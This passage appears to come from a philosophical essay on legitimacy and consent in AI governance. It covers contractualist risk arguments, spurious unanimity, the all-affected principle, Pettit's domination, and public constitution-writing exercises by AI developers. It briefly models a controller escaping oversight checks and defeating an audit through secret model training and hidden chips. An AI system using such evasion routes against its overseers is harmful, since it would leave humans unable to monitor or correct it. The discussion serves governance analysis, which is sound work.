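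Rüger finds this argument seductive but thinks it leads to conclusions that contractualists should not accept. In his counterexample, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, and you must choose where he shoots. One box is made of ordinary glass, and a shot at it will kill the person inside. The other 25 are made of heavy glass, and shots at those will disfigure their occupants, lowering their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that a hostage called Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that you should spare her.

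Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where. Each hostage's expected well-being is 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the rest. On Frick's view, you should therefore let him kill whoever is in the ordinary box. Rüger cannot see why opaque glass should make this acceptable, because somebody still dies to spare other people a much smaller harm.

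*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes a dilemma for contractualism. If people may object to a policy based on what actually happened, most public policy becomes hard to justify, because most policies create risks and somebody ends up suffering from them. If they may object based only on what they could expect, it is unclear how contractualism differs from adding up harms and benefits.

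The choice between the two views can change how strict the checks on AI should be. In one example, strict checks give everyone an outcome worth 60 for certain. Looser checks give each person a 98% chance of 62 and a 2% chance of 0, because a controller might escape the checks and crush them. The looser checks have a higher expected value, about 60.8, so someone who judges by prospects prefers them, while someone who judges by outcomes prefers the strict checks, because a victim of the looser ones loses 60 so that others can gain 2.

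It also matters whether people share the same fate. A 2% risk for each person might mean that a controller will certainly crush 2% of the population, or that it has a 2% chance of crushing everyone. Each person's prospects are the same either way, but the first case is sure to have victims and the second will probably have none. Rüger thinks people who judge by outcomes should take into account how likely it is that there will be victims, which would make them object more to the certain persecution of a few than to the small chance of crushing everyone.

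### The person the rules failed

Suppose a society chose the looser checks, a controller escaped them, and one of the victims, a journalist, lost her home and her liberty. The controller clearly wronged her, but she may also have a complaint against the people who chose the checks.

Someone who judges by prospects would tell her that the looser checks were the better choice for her at the time, and nobody could have known she would be a victim. Someone who judges by outcomes would say she had good reason to reject those checks, because other people's slightly better lives were not worth the loss of hers.

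Her prospects justify the looser checks to her only if they were as good as everyone else's. Controllers are more likely to target journalists than dentists. If her risk was 10% instead of 2%, the looser checks were worth only 55.8 to her, so she would have been better off with the strict ones even before anyone knew what would happen. People who justify a rule by prospects therefore have to check whether anyone already faced a higher risk than others when they chose it.

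We can also learn little from the journalist's prospects about what anyone owes her now. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism cannot explain why the victims of useful but risky activities should receive reasonable compensation. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes counting both the harm people suffer and the risks they have to live under. This seems right for the journalist, who has lost her liberty and probably spent years before that being careful about what she wrote.

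### The controller who means well

Another winner is benign and wants to use AI to cure a disease, but the overseers insist on a six-month review. In the society with 100 positions, a benign controller without checks would give everyone else 80 instead of 60. This controller can truthfully say the checks make everybody worse off.

Someone who judges by prospects would answer that the checks were a good bet, even though they turned out to be unnecessary. Dworkin's example of the painting's owner shows why that isn't enough, since the controller now knows something that people didn't know when they made the bet. But the public still doesn't know it. A bad controller would also claim to be benign, so if nine out of ten possible controllers are benign and all ten say so, the chance that the actual controller is benign is still nine in ten after the public hears the claim. Everyone except the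 controller therefore still has the same reason for the checks.

Checks are also preferable when judged by their outcomes, because they reduce the largest loss anyone could suffer. The case for them is less clear if bad controllers are very rare.

The controller's best argument is on behalf of patients who will die during the review, and Frick's theory supports it. In another of his examples, which Rüger also discusses, a mining company can either rescue a trapped miner, Jones, or spend the money on safety measures that would lower the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other miners, saving two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones, because a person facing certain death has a stronger claim than anyone whose risk would fall by two percentage points. Patients who will die without the cure are like Jones, and the people the review protects are like the other miners.

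Frick admits that the theory goes too far if the safety measures would save 20 of 1,000 other miners. He would then let other moral principles, such as concern about the much greater loss of life, override it. An unchecked controller could endanger millions, so the same principles would support the review. But Rüger objects that a theory is not worth much if it must be overridden by other principles whenever it gives the wrong answer. Defending the review this way also means adding up many people's risks, which contractualists had hoped to avoid.

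The overseers may not have to choose between the patients and the public. They could release one medicine early without giving the controller freedom to do anything else. If they refuse for no good reason, the patients have a complaint about that decision, but not about having overseers.

### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Real agreement can also be misleading. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes people who disagree about a constitutional amendment and are choosing a rule for voting on it. Supporters and opponents each think more than two thirds of voters are on their side. Both welcome a rule that requires a two-thirds majority because they expect to win under it, but they can't both be right. The economist Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity, meaning agreement that exists only because people's beliefs conflict.

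*(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) mentions an earlier example, a duel that both men want to fight. Each wants to be the one who survives, and expects to be, so their opposite wishes and opposite beliefs cancel out.

AI contenders could reject checks in the same way. Suppose two rivals value victory without checks at 100, defeat at 0, and a world with checks at 60. If each thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, each expects a value of 80 from an unchecked race and prefers that to checks. But their chances cannot add up to more than 100%, so if they agreed on the odds, at least one would have a chance of 50% or less and would prefer checks.

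Rivals could also accept a bad check because each expects to escape it. Suppose a rule has an exception for national security, and each rival thinks there is an 80% chance that it will be the one to use the exception while the other obeys. A rival gains 20 if the rule binds only the other side and loses 30 if it binds only itself, so each expects to gain 10 and signs. If both thought the odds were even, each would expect to lose 5, so their agreement shows only that each expects to escape the rule.

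A simple test is whether each party would still accept the rule if it adopted the other's estimate of the odds. The rule with the loophole fails this test. In the earlier bargain between cautious rivals, the limits that burden the winner only slightly pass, because a rival accepted them whenever its chance of winning was below about 98%. Two rivals who each put their own chances at 90% would sign, and both would still want the limits if they learned their chances were only 10%.

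This test misses some cases. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) finds that spurious unanimity can arise even when people accept the same range of beliefs. Two rivals might agree that the leader's chance is between 20% and 80% but have different figures in mind when they decide.

People may also agree only because each lacks a piece of information that somebody else has. Mongin and Marcus Pivato call this problem complementary ignorance, and *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) discusses it. Suppose a controller can defeat an audit only by both training a model in secret and hiding the chips. A company knows how to do the training, and a government knows how to hide the chips. Each thinks the step it doesn't know how to do is probably impossible, so both trust the audit and sign the agreement. If they shared what they knew, they would see that a controller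 could defeat the audit.

*When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) recounts earlier proofs by Mongin and others about combining people's views into one consistent ranking. Under standard assumptions, if people's beliefs differ, a ranking that always respects unanimous preferences has to follow one person's preferences and ignore everyone else's. An analyst therefore needs to know why people agree before treating their agreement as a justification. This applies to imagined agreements too, because the analyst has to decide what the imagined people believe about the odds.

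### Limiting power and granting it

A case for limits might survive all this because it has to show less than a case for obedience does. Enoch points out that consent can have several effects. A boxer who enters the ring makes it permissible for an opponent to punch him. Someone who promises to meet a friend for lunch acquires a duty to be there, and people who accept an arbitrator give her the power to create new duties for them. Rulers claim the power to create duties. People who want to limit a controller may only need to show that doing so is permissible.

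That is often easier to show. A homeowner may lock the door without asking what burglars would have agreed to. Likewise, if nobody has a right to command everyone else, people who stop a controller from doing so take nothing that belongs to the controller. The imagined agreement then only needs to help show that the limit is not a trick by one contender against another. It can do this even if Dworkin is right that it binds nobody.

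But many checks also give power to the people who carry them out. Overseers who can block a decision can demand favours for approving it, and auditors learn secrets they could sell. Hobbes claimed that whoever enforces the limits on a ruler is the real ruler, and his claim fits an agency that could send inspectors into any country and shut down its datacentres.

How much justification a check needs therefore depends on what it makes people do. Engineers who refuse to build a system loyal to one person need no authority over anybody. An auditor with a legal right to enter a laboratory relies on the authority of the state whose law requires the company to let the auditor in. A worldwide inspection agency would need the power to create duties for governments and companies everywhere, and on Enoch's account no imagined agreement can provide that power.

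The comparison with a locked door fails in two other cases. A lock burdens only the burglar, but when a review delays a cure, patients die, so the overseers have to justify the review to patients as well as to the controller. And if the controller is an elected government, limits also reduce what its voters can decide. Those voters can fairly insist on a real say in the limits, but they have no similar claim to an unlimited government that rules people abroad.

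## People who bear the effects and have no say

Most people will never compete for control of advanced AI. In the choices that Rawls and Harsanyi imagined, a farmer in Malawi counts as much as the head of an AI company, because the person choosing might turn out to be either. In a real bargain between rivals, the farmer counts only for what he can offer or withhold, which is close to nothing. He belongs to the affected public, meaning everyone who bears the risks or effects of AI developers' decisions but has no vote, seat or veto.

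### A third party to the bargain

In Forethought's two-rival model, both rivals value resources by order of magnitude, so racing for all 10,000 units at even odds is worth only 100 units to each, while an even split gives each 5,000. The table adds a third country that values resources the same way, takes no part in the race, and ends up with 1 unit whoever wins. It shows what happens if the rivals give that country part of the prize and split the rest evenly.

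| Third country's share | Units it ends up with | Its utility | Each rival's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 3.6990 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1 | 3.6985 |
| 1% | 100 | 2 | 3.6946 |
| One third | 3,333 | 3.5229 | 3.5229 |

Each rival expects a utility of only 2 from racing, so both would prefer any row of the table to a race. They could give away 9,800 of the 10,000 units and be no worse off than if they had raced. But the rivals can sign without the third country and lose nothing if it refuses, so it can't demand any of this and receives only what they choose to give.

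Giving the third country a share of just 0.1% would make it ten times richer and take 5 of each rival's 5,000 units. Measured in utility, the country would gain about 2,300 times what either rival would lose. Bostrom and colleagues similarly argue that an extremely rich state might do far more good by raising its giving from nothing to 0.1% than from 0.1% to 10%.

Someone who could turn out to be any of the three countries would choose equal thirds. Harsanyi's chooser would do so because equal thirds give the highest average utility, and a follower of maximin because they make the worst position as good as possible. With the same prize and the same attitudes to risk, the third country gets a third of everything in the imagined choice and nothing in the real one.

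Forethought's basic case for early deals is that they improve every signer's prospects and hurt nobody else. That is plausible for two people who insure each other's savings. When two rival powers divide the future between them, whether anyone else is hurt depends on where the 10,000 units come from, since the rivals start with only 20. If new industry produces the rest, other countries lose nothing they had, but if the prize includes minerals or seabed that other countries own or share, the pact takes those resources from them.

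A pact can also end a competition that outsiders benefit from. During the race, each rival may offer a small country cheap access to its AI in return for a port or a vote at the United Nations. Once the rivals have settled, neither needs to make such offers. Still, a pact that ignores the small country could be better for it than no pact, if the race would otherwise have led to a war or an accident that killed its people too.

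Some outsiders, such as those who make parts for AI chips, have something to trade and can bargain for as long as the contenders need it. The farmer has no such leverage, so an analyst can leave him out of a model of the race without changing the result. For example, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of interactions between two primary actors, the United States and China.

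### Who can say no to a developer

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the company's trust chooses four of the seven directors and its founders control the choice of the other three, which leaves people who buy the shares little say. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement for the company to defer to its board on whether to release a dangerous model.

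Under the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), OpenAI's nonprofit foundation keeps its power over the company's board as long as it holds a special class of stock. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists eight people on the foundation's board, including the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board in September 2026.

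Altman or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The foundation's safety committee can stop a release even if the model meets the company's own standards, and the committee's chair does not sit on the company's board. But Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law quoted by Stokel-Walker, says it is hard to know how well such companies are governed because they don't have to publish much.

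OpenAI's other investors have little formal power for the amount they have invested. Mint's *Sam Altman's side hustles blur the line* reported that some shareholders were privately asking whether Altman should take the company public, and had suggested the board's chair as a successor. These shareholders cannot appoint the directors who would make that change. Staff have no formal say either, but they can threaten to leave, and in 2023 they brought Altman back by doing so.

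Home governments can do more. OpenAI needed permission from the attorneys general of California and Delaware to restructure in 2025, and they obtained 20 concessions in return. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the most important one requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not its shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security. Voters in both states elect their attorney general, so they had at least a distant influence on the terms.

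The farmer in Malawi had no say. His government can restrict what companies sell in Malawi, but a company can easily do without that market, and a sales ban would not stop anyone from building a dangerous system in California. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which must consider other people's interests as well as their shareholders'. But Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties* points out that the board decides how much weight those interests get. The directors should therefore consider the farmer's interests, but he can't make them do it.

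### Costs without consent

If developers put the farmer at risk without his agreement, he bears an external cost in Buchanan and Tullock's sense. Even a unanimity rule protects only the people whose consent it requires. If all ten overseers of an AI system must approve each use, any overseer can block a use that would put them at risk, but the group might still approve uses that put other people at risk.

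In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock test an action by whether the people who gain from it could pay everyone else enough to agree to it. Suppose that releasing an AI system is worth $10 billion to its developer and exposes 8 billion people to a small risk. If each person would accept the risk for $1, the developer could pay them all and keep $2 billion. At $2 each, the payments would total $16 billion, more than the release is worth to the developer, so the release would fail the test.

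The result depends on who has to pay whom. Suppose the developer already has a right to release the system, and the public must pay it to hold back. People who would want $2 to accept the risk may be able to spare only 50 cents to avoid it, so they raise $4 billion and the release goes ahead. Buchanan and Tullock start from whatever rights people already have, so in their example of the smoking factory, the neighbours may have to pay for the filter. By the same reasoning, the farmer might have to pay an AI company to be careful.

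An external cost therefore gives the farmer a reason to complain, but others owe him protection only if he also has a right not to have the risk imposed on him. Most people would grant him that right for a risk of death or permanent subjection. They would be less willing to grant a translator the right to keep customers who now prefer AI, even though the translator may lose a livelihood without them.

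### The girl in Azerbaijan

Bostrom and colleagues imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If someone builds AI far beyond human ability and it goes disastrously wrong, she suffers along with everyone else. They argue that fairness therefore gives her a claim to a share of the benefits that matches her risk if it goes well.

They generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider arranging compensation for people put at risk by someone else's activity, whether or not the harm ever happens. This matters most when nobody could compensate the victims afterwards, because they would be dead or the people responsible could not pay.

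Suppose the risk of death is 1% and each life is worth $10 million. The girl's share is then $100,000, and the total for 8 billion people is $800 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year. No developer could pay that in advance. It might become affordable if AI made the world enormously richer, and Bostrom and colleagues say the girl should get her share in just that case. Valuing each person's life according to their income would reduce the total, but the poorest people would then get the least for facing the same risk of death.

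Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that innovators also create benefits that nobody pays them for, and that applying the principle by charging them for the risks without crediting them for those benefits could discourage useful work. A developer might add that the girl will get better medicine from AI anyway, so she already has her share. If so, the principle would require nothing more.

It also has more to do with money than with limits on power. The girl would need checks to stop a controller from cutting off her payments, but a company could pay her reliably and still decide everything without her. A fair price doesn't make up for failing to ask her either, because imagined consent cannot replace a person's right to decide.

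### A say for everyone affected

Some theorists of democracy would give her that right. Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should be able to take part in making it. People usually accept that only a country's own citizens vote in its elections. Goodin suggests in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that this once made moral sense because people dealt mostly with their neighbours, and did so often, deeply and on many subjects. Distance was only a rough guide to how much people affected one another, and it is now a poor one. AI makes it even less reliable, since a model released in San Francisco can reach Malawi the same day.

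It is hard to determine whom a decision affects. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, sets out Goodin's earlier argument that a decision's effects depend on what people decide, so nobody can list the affected people beforehand. Suppose a company is choosing between a model that will put translators out of work and one that will do the same to accountants. If only those who end up losing work have a right to vote, nobody can hold the vote until the company has chosen. Giving a vote to everyone whom any available option might affect would avoid this problem, but it would include nearly everybody, because money spent on one thing could always have gone to something else. Goodin accepts that the principle would, ideally, give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world".

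Lagerspetz objects that this makes the principle useless for drawing boundaries. When a vote of all humanity is impossible, a vote of the next largest group isn't necessarily second best. Under the principle, a company might be wrong to release a dangerous AI model without asking the world. But it wouldn't follow that the US Congress should decide instead, and Congress might be worse for the farmer than the company.

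Lagerspetz also worries about including too many people. In his example, a decision affects a thousand people, but another million with nothing at stake can also vote. Goodin replies that the million would vote more or less at random and cancel one another out. But if a million people voted by coin flip, the typical margin between the two sides would be about a thousand votes, so the thousand affected people would lose about one time in six even if they all voted the same way. If they split 600 to 400, their majority would lose about 42% of the time. Lagerspetz expects real voters to be worse than random, because they bring prejudices and mistaken ideas about their interests.

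The principle works better in a weaker form. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, explain that influence can take forms other than a vote, such as a right to speak before a decision or a duty on the decision-makers to review how it will affect other people. The principle can also be used to identify cases that need a closer look, whenever somebody's important interests suffer and they have no way to respond. Many of its defenders apply it to companies and rich individuals as well as to governments.

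Another way to narrow it is to count only certain interests. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* ties inclusion to people's essential interests in developing and governing themselves. On this version, the farmer has a claim to a say when someone proposes to change whose orders military AI obeys, since his liberty could depend on it, but not in how politely a chatbot declines a request.

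There is still the practical question of how to ask him. Steven Boykey Sidley, a professor at the University of Johannesburg, argued in a Daily Maverick column that people should vote on AI, but admitted, "I have no idea what you would even ask on the ballot paper."

### Living by someone's leave

A controller could compensate the farmer, consult him and treat him well, and the farmer might still have a complaint. The philosopher Philip Pettit traces this complaint to ancient Rome. In Persuasion's *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, he explains that a slave with a gentle and gullible master could do almost anything he liked, but the Romans did not call him free because he acted only with his master's permission.

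Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, calls this domination. One person dominates another if they have the power to interfere in the other's choices more or less at will, even if they never use it. Interfering includes removing an option, penalizing it, deceiving the person about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. In his example, an employer could fire employees for their political views but lets them speak freely at election time. The employees can say what they want, but only with the employer's permission.

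Of the four grounds, this one supports checks most directly, because it doesn't depend on how likely a controller is to behave badly. In the society of 100 positions, dropping the checks on a controller who is certain to be benign raises everyone else from 60 units to 80. On Pettit's view, people would give up their freedom for the extra 20 units, even if nobody ever interfered with them.

A concession does not end domination if whoever made it can still take it back. Pettit's example is the British Parliament, which repealed an unpopular tax on its American colonies in the 1760s while declaring that it had the right to impose such taxes whenever it wished. An AI company that withdrew a surveillance tool after protests but kept the right to bring it back would be in much the same position.

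Pettit thinks people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, even if their security is imperfect. Social pressure alone can sometimes provide this protection. He also limits the most serious complaints to those about basic liberties, such as speaking, moving home and managing one's own affairs.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks the deeper wrong is subordination, which means ranking below another person in a social hierarchy. As Pettit describes it, subordination exists only between individuals who have a genuine relationship and are aware of the difference in power. A farmer who had never heard of the company that could cut off his country's food supply would not be subordinate to it in this sense. Kolodny accepts that being under alien power can be objectionable too. Pettit would say that the company dominates the farmer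 whether or not the farmer knows it.

However, domination requires a power that somebody has now. A company that may gain a decisive advantage in five years cannot yet interfere at will with the farmer's basic liberties. On Pettit's account, it is wrong for anyone to hold the position of an unchecked controller, and people have a reason to stop anyone from reaching it, but this does not show that today's developers already dominate the whole world.

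It also sets strict requirements for who does the checking, because if two rivals restrain only each other, the farmer has two possible masters instead of one.

### Only a company

A developer might object that this treats a business like a king, when companies make products and customers decide whether to buy them. Sidley raises this objection himself in his column, adding that governments step in to forbid things like poisons and child labour.

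Many people who reject the all-affected principle accept a narrower one, under which only those who must obey a government have a right to a say in it. A company cannot tax, conscript or imprison people. Nobody has to obey Anthropic or OpenAI, so the narrower principle gives the public no right to a say in what they do. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, objects that a company makes political choices for the public when it writes the principles that its models follow. This objection is stronger against a model that courts and ministries rely on than against one of a dozen writing assistants. For most products, the company's case is stronger than Abiri's. But if a company's AI could overpower a state, the company's lack of legal authority would no longer matter.

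Customers can also leave, and because three companies are nearly tied for the lead, they have comparable alternatives. This gives every developer a reason to keep its users happy. It doesn't help people who were never customers, and even a customer who cancels a subscription is still exposed to the risk of a catastrophe.

Staff can leave too, but Pettit notes that a worker who loses a job has to find another and may carry a mark on their record. He therefore thinks employers often have power over staff who are formally free to go. He also denies that signing a contract makes it acceptable for one side to dominate the other. Engineers with rare skills can leave much more easily than most workers, and a mass resignation could stop a company from doing something terrible. But they would decide whether to resign based on their own consciences and finances, and the farmer can't instruct them or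 hold them to account.

The developer's best point is that governments already represent their citizens. The concessions that California and Delaware won from OpenAI show that this can work. It works less well when the government is a contender, and it can fail foreigners completely even when democracy works perfectly. Fung and Gray illustrate this with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries get milder weather and others get worse storms. If Americans expected to gain and voted to let him continue, people abroad in the path of the storms would have no lawful way to stop him.

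Sidley's own answer is that the harms of AI are harder to police than poison, because nobody can trace a change in someone's opinions back to its source. That may be true of persuasion, but the danger in a seizure of power is that everyone might see who was responsible and be unable to do anything about it.

### What the contenders' agreement is worth

Suppose two of the 100 positions belong to contenders, who are choosing between two agreements. A strict one gives everybody 60. A looser one protects the contenders from each other, and gives each of them 80 and everybody else 50. Both contenders prefer the looser agreement, so they adopt it. A person with an equal chance of being in any of the 100 positions would expect only 50.6 from it and choose the strict one.

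The case for checks is therefore stronger because some people have no say, but it is also harder to claim that everyone agreed to those checks. Someone who has no chance of becoming the controller could lose without any chance of gaining, and usually can't bargain, move away or buy protection. But the contenders' agreement is evidence only of what contenders will accept. Because they don't know which of them will win, they have a reason to protect the losing contenders, but this reason doesn't extend to people who were never contenders. Extending the argument to outsiders such as the farmer requires the moral premise that people should choose rules without favouring their own position.

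The contenders also can't assume that the farmer wants the strictest rules available. A country with few doctors may be more willing than a rich one to risk releasing a medical system early, and its people might reject a long safety review that Californians would welcome. The farmer's lack of a say matters more for a review that could delay his treatment than for a ban on using AI to seize power, which takes nothing away from him.

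## Ways of giving the public a say, and what they have achieved

AI companies, scholars and politicians have tried or proposed several ways to involve people who have no formal say over AI. A public process could produce real consent to limits on a controller, which an imagined agreement cannot. It might only give analysts evidence of what people would accept, or give people some influence over a decision that somebody else makes. The result depends on who takes part, what they may decide, and whether developers have to comply.

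### A thousand Americans write rules for a chatbot

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked members of the American public to help write principles for a chatbot. Anthropic already trained its Claude models using Constitutional AI, a method that rewards a model for answers that fit a written list of principles. Anthropic thought the project might be one of the first in which members of the public had collectively directed a language model's behaviour through online deliberation.

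For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population in age, gender, income and region, leaving out people who had never come across generative AI. Participants used Polis, a platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. Each person normally had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and ideas that this kind of training could not implement, which left 275.

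A statement needed more than a simple majority to get into the constitution. Software sorted participants into two groups with different voting patterns, one nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other, and the cut-off was about 0.72. A statement supported by 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one would have the support of about 76% of all participants, but it would score only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38 and be left out. A statement with 86% support in both groups would score 0.74 and get in.

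*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The scoring does protect a minority that is large and distinctive enough for the software to detect, but not one scattered across both groups. A statement scores 0.90 if 5% of each group object to it on religious grounds and everyone else agrees.

The organisers set the cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. This made the two documents easier to compare, but participants had no say in how much agreement a principle should need. The organisers therefore made what Buchanan and Tullock call the constitutional choice, the choice of the rules under which the public voted.

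The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public's version emphasized impartiality and accessibility more, including accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's version did about as well as the other on language and mathematics tests, and showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

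The public's model was two to three percentage points worse at reflecting Americans' political opinions, for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion on politics. People may want an AI system to be more impartial than they are, so they might not choose the model that best reflects their opinions.

The study did not directly measure how well either model followed its principles. It also did not specify what the models should do when principles conflicted. This second gap is serious for limits on power, because a rule against helping someone seize control matters most when it conflicts with an instruction to be helpful.

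### What the companies did with the answers

Anthropic put one of the public's principles into its products. *The Claude 3 Model Family*, its report on models announced in March 2024, says the company added a principle about being understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic had published most of the other principles before the exercise.

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer constitution. It said it had sought feedback from outside experts and from earlier Claude models. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, complains that the new document doesn't mention the 2023 experiment and that the company ignored its own evidence that public input works. "Ignored" is a little unfair, given the principle on disability, but one principle is a small result from 38,252 votes.

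Two years later, OpenAI ran a comparable exercise, *Collective alignment* (2025), in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to prompts that the company had selected. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models, which the participants did not review directly. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. This figure may overstate support for the rules, because the ranking model had learned from data about human preferences. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

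OpenAI's staff and models turned these disagreements into proposed changes. The company's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and set the rest aside. OpenAI said it was less likely to change rules that rank higher in its hierarchy. It did not check the final proposals with participants. Participants had to read English, which would exclude many of the people OpenAI's decisions affect.

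Surveys can reach many more people but require less of each one. In late 2025, Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans through the polling company YouGov. While 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, only 20% trusted the federal government to decide how it is developed and used. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide, and 43% trusted independent experts, the highest share for any group. People who want the government involved but don't trust it to decide may want a check on the companies more than a different controller.

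Survey results also depend on the question. In Anthropic's survey, 27% put slowing AI development for safety among their top three ways of making AI serve humanity. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a more recent poll in which 63% favoured pausing AI development and datacentre construction to put safeguards in place. Opinion may have shifted between the polls, but it is also easier to approve of a pause than to rank it among one's top three priorities.

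In *Inviting hard questions* (2026), Anthropic asks the public to send in questions about AI and promises to report what it does about them. This gives people some influence, since breaking a public promise is embarrassing, but the company still decides what to do.

All this is useful evidence of what people want, but weaker evidence of which limits they would accept on a controller, because both constitution exercises were about how a chatbot should behave, not who should control it.

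### Rules that the public would ratify

Abiri wants developers to have to follow principles that the public has approved. He thinks rules written by a company lack legitimacy for two reasons. First, people often can't follow the reasoning behind an AI system's decision, so they can't judge whether it was fair. Publishing the system's principles helps somewhat, since people can at least debate the general rules. Second, authority in a democracy comes partly from a community that argues about its laws and can change them, and a company writing rules for all of humanity has no such community. He compares Anthropic's constitution to Facebook's Oversight Board, which resembles a supreme court but applies the company's own rules.

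Under his proposal, a country would first teach its people about AI, then collect their ideas through hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations. A smaller group of experts, officials and representatives of interested parties would draft the constitution, mostly in private so that its members could compromise. The public would then debate the draft and ratify it, perhaps in a referendum or through an elected body.

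General principles do not settle hard cases, so Abiri also proposes AI courts. Anyone who thought an AI system had violated the constitution could sue, and the rulings would become precedents for training later models. For example, a court might rule that a lending system had discriminated against qualified applicants from minority neighbourhoods, and developers would then train new models to avoid that pattern. The rulings would have less effect on models already in use, because developers cannot constantly retrain them.

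The constitution would apply to every model above a certain size or capability, whether a company or a government ran it. A country could enforce it by fining developers who did not train their models on it, or by shielding those who did from some lawsuits. Independent auditors would test how the models behaved.

This would cover more than Anthropic's constitution, which the company wrote for its general-access models. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* points out that the constitution did not govern military use, so the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons depended on a contract.

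A referendum would come closer to real consent than any company's consultation has, but voters could only accept or reject the draft in front of them. Suppose they value the existing company-written rules at 40, the draft at 45, and the best rules anyone could have written at 80. They would ratify the draft, even though it achieves only an eighth of the possible improvement. Whoever dominates the private drafting stage would therefore have a lot of power. The vote would also leave out foreigners and bind the minority who voted no.

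Abiri calls the proposal a thought experiment, partly because it assumes that training on a constitution works as well as developers claim. Even if it does, a controller could train a private copy without the rules, so the public would also need to ratify limits on the controller.

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) suggests using the government's buying power to give the public a say. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would study AI for three months and then serve for two years. They would choose three constitutions from those submitted by AI companies, research organisations, and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. To win federal contracts, a developer would have to train its models on one of the three.

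Developers could refuse and give up the contracts, so the council could influence but not compel them. Experts from government and industry would also prepare the council's training materials, which could shape its members' views before they met. The council would be a poor check on the federal government, which could change its own buying rules if it became the controller.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a globally representative citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments. It compares the AI race to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. The stag is slowing down together to make AI safe, and the hare is the lead a developer can get by racing alone.

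Suppose a developer gets 10 if it and its rival both slow down, 0 if it slows down alone, and 4 if it races, whatever its rival does. It will slow down if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that its rival will too. Landemore and Tang think inspections and a witness every side trusts could provide that confidence. But if racing while the rival slows down would give the developer a decisive advantage worth 15, it does better by racing whatever it expects the rival to do. Trust would then not be enough, and someone would have to enforce the agreement. An assembly independent of governments could give people like the farmer in Malawi a voice, but it would have no police or courts of its own.

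### What voters could decide in 2026

American voters had more formal power in the November 2026 elections, but little of it concerned who controls AI. The Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control of them in January 2027. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

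Voters in a congressional election choose candidates on AI and every other issue at once. Suppose 63 out of 100 voters want a pause in AI development, but only eight choose a candidate on that basis, six in favour of a pause and two against. A candidate who supports a pause then gains a net four votes, and could lose more than that over taxes. Developers can also spend money to influence campaigns. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Even when such money supports regulation, it gives a company more influence than a voter has over the rules that will bind the company.

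Some members of Congress want to decide whether anyone may build the most powerful systems. Common Dreams reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would ban developing or deploying AI far beyond human ability, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a new cabinet-level agency. After the election, Sanders urged the new majority to pass such a ban, a pause and a national moratorium on datacentres. President Trump could veto these bills. Austin recounts that Trump had threatened to use criminal and regulatory powers against AI companies if they tried to slow down.

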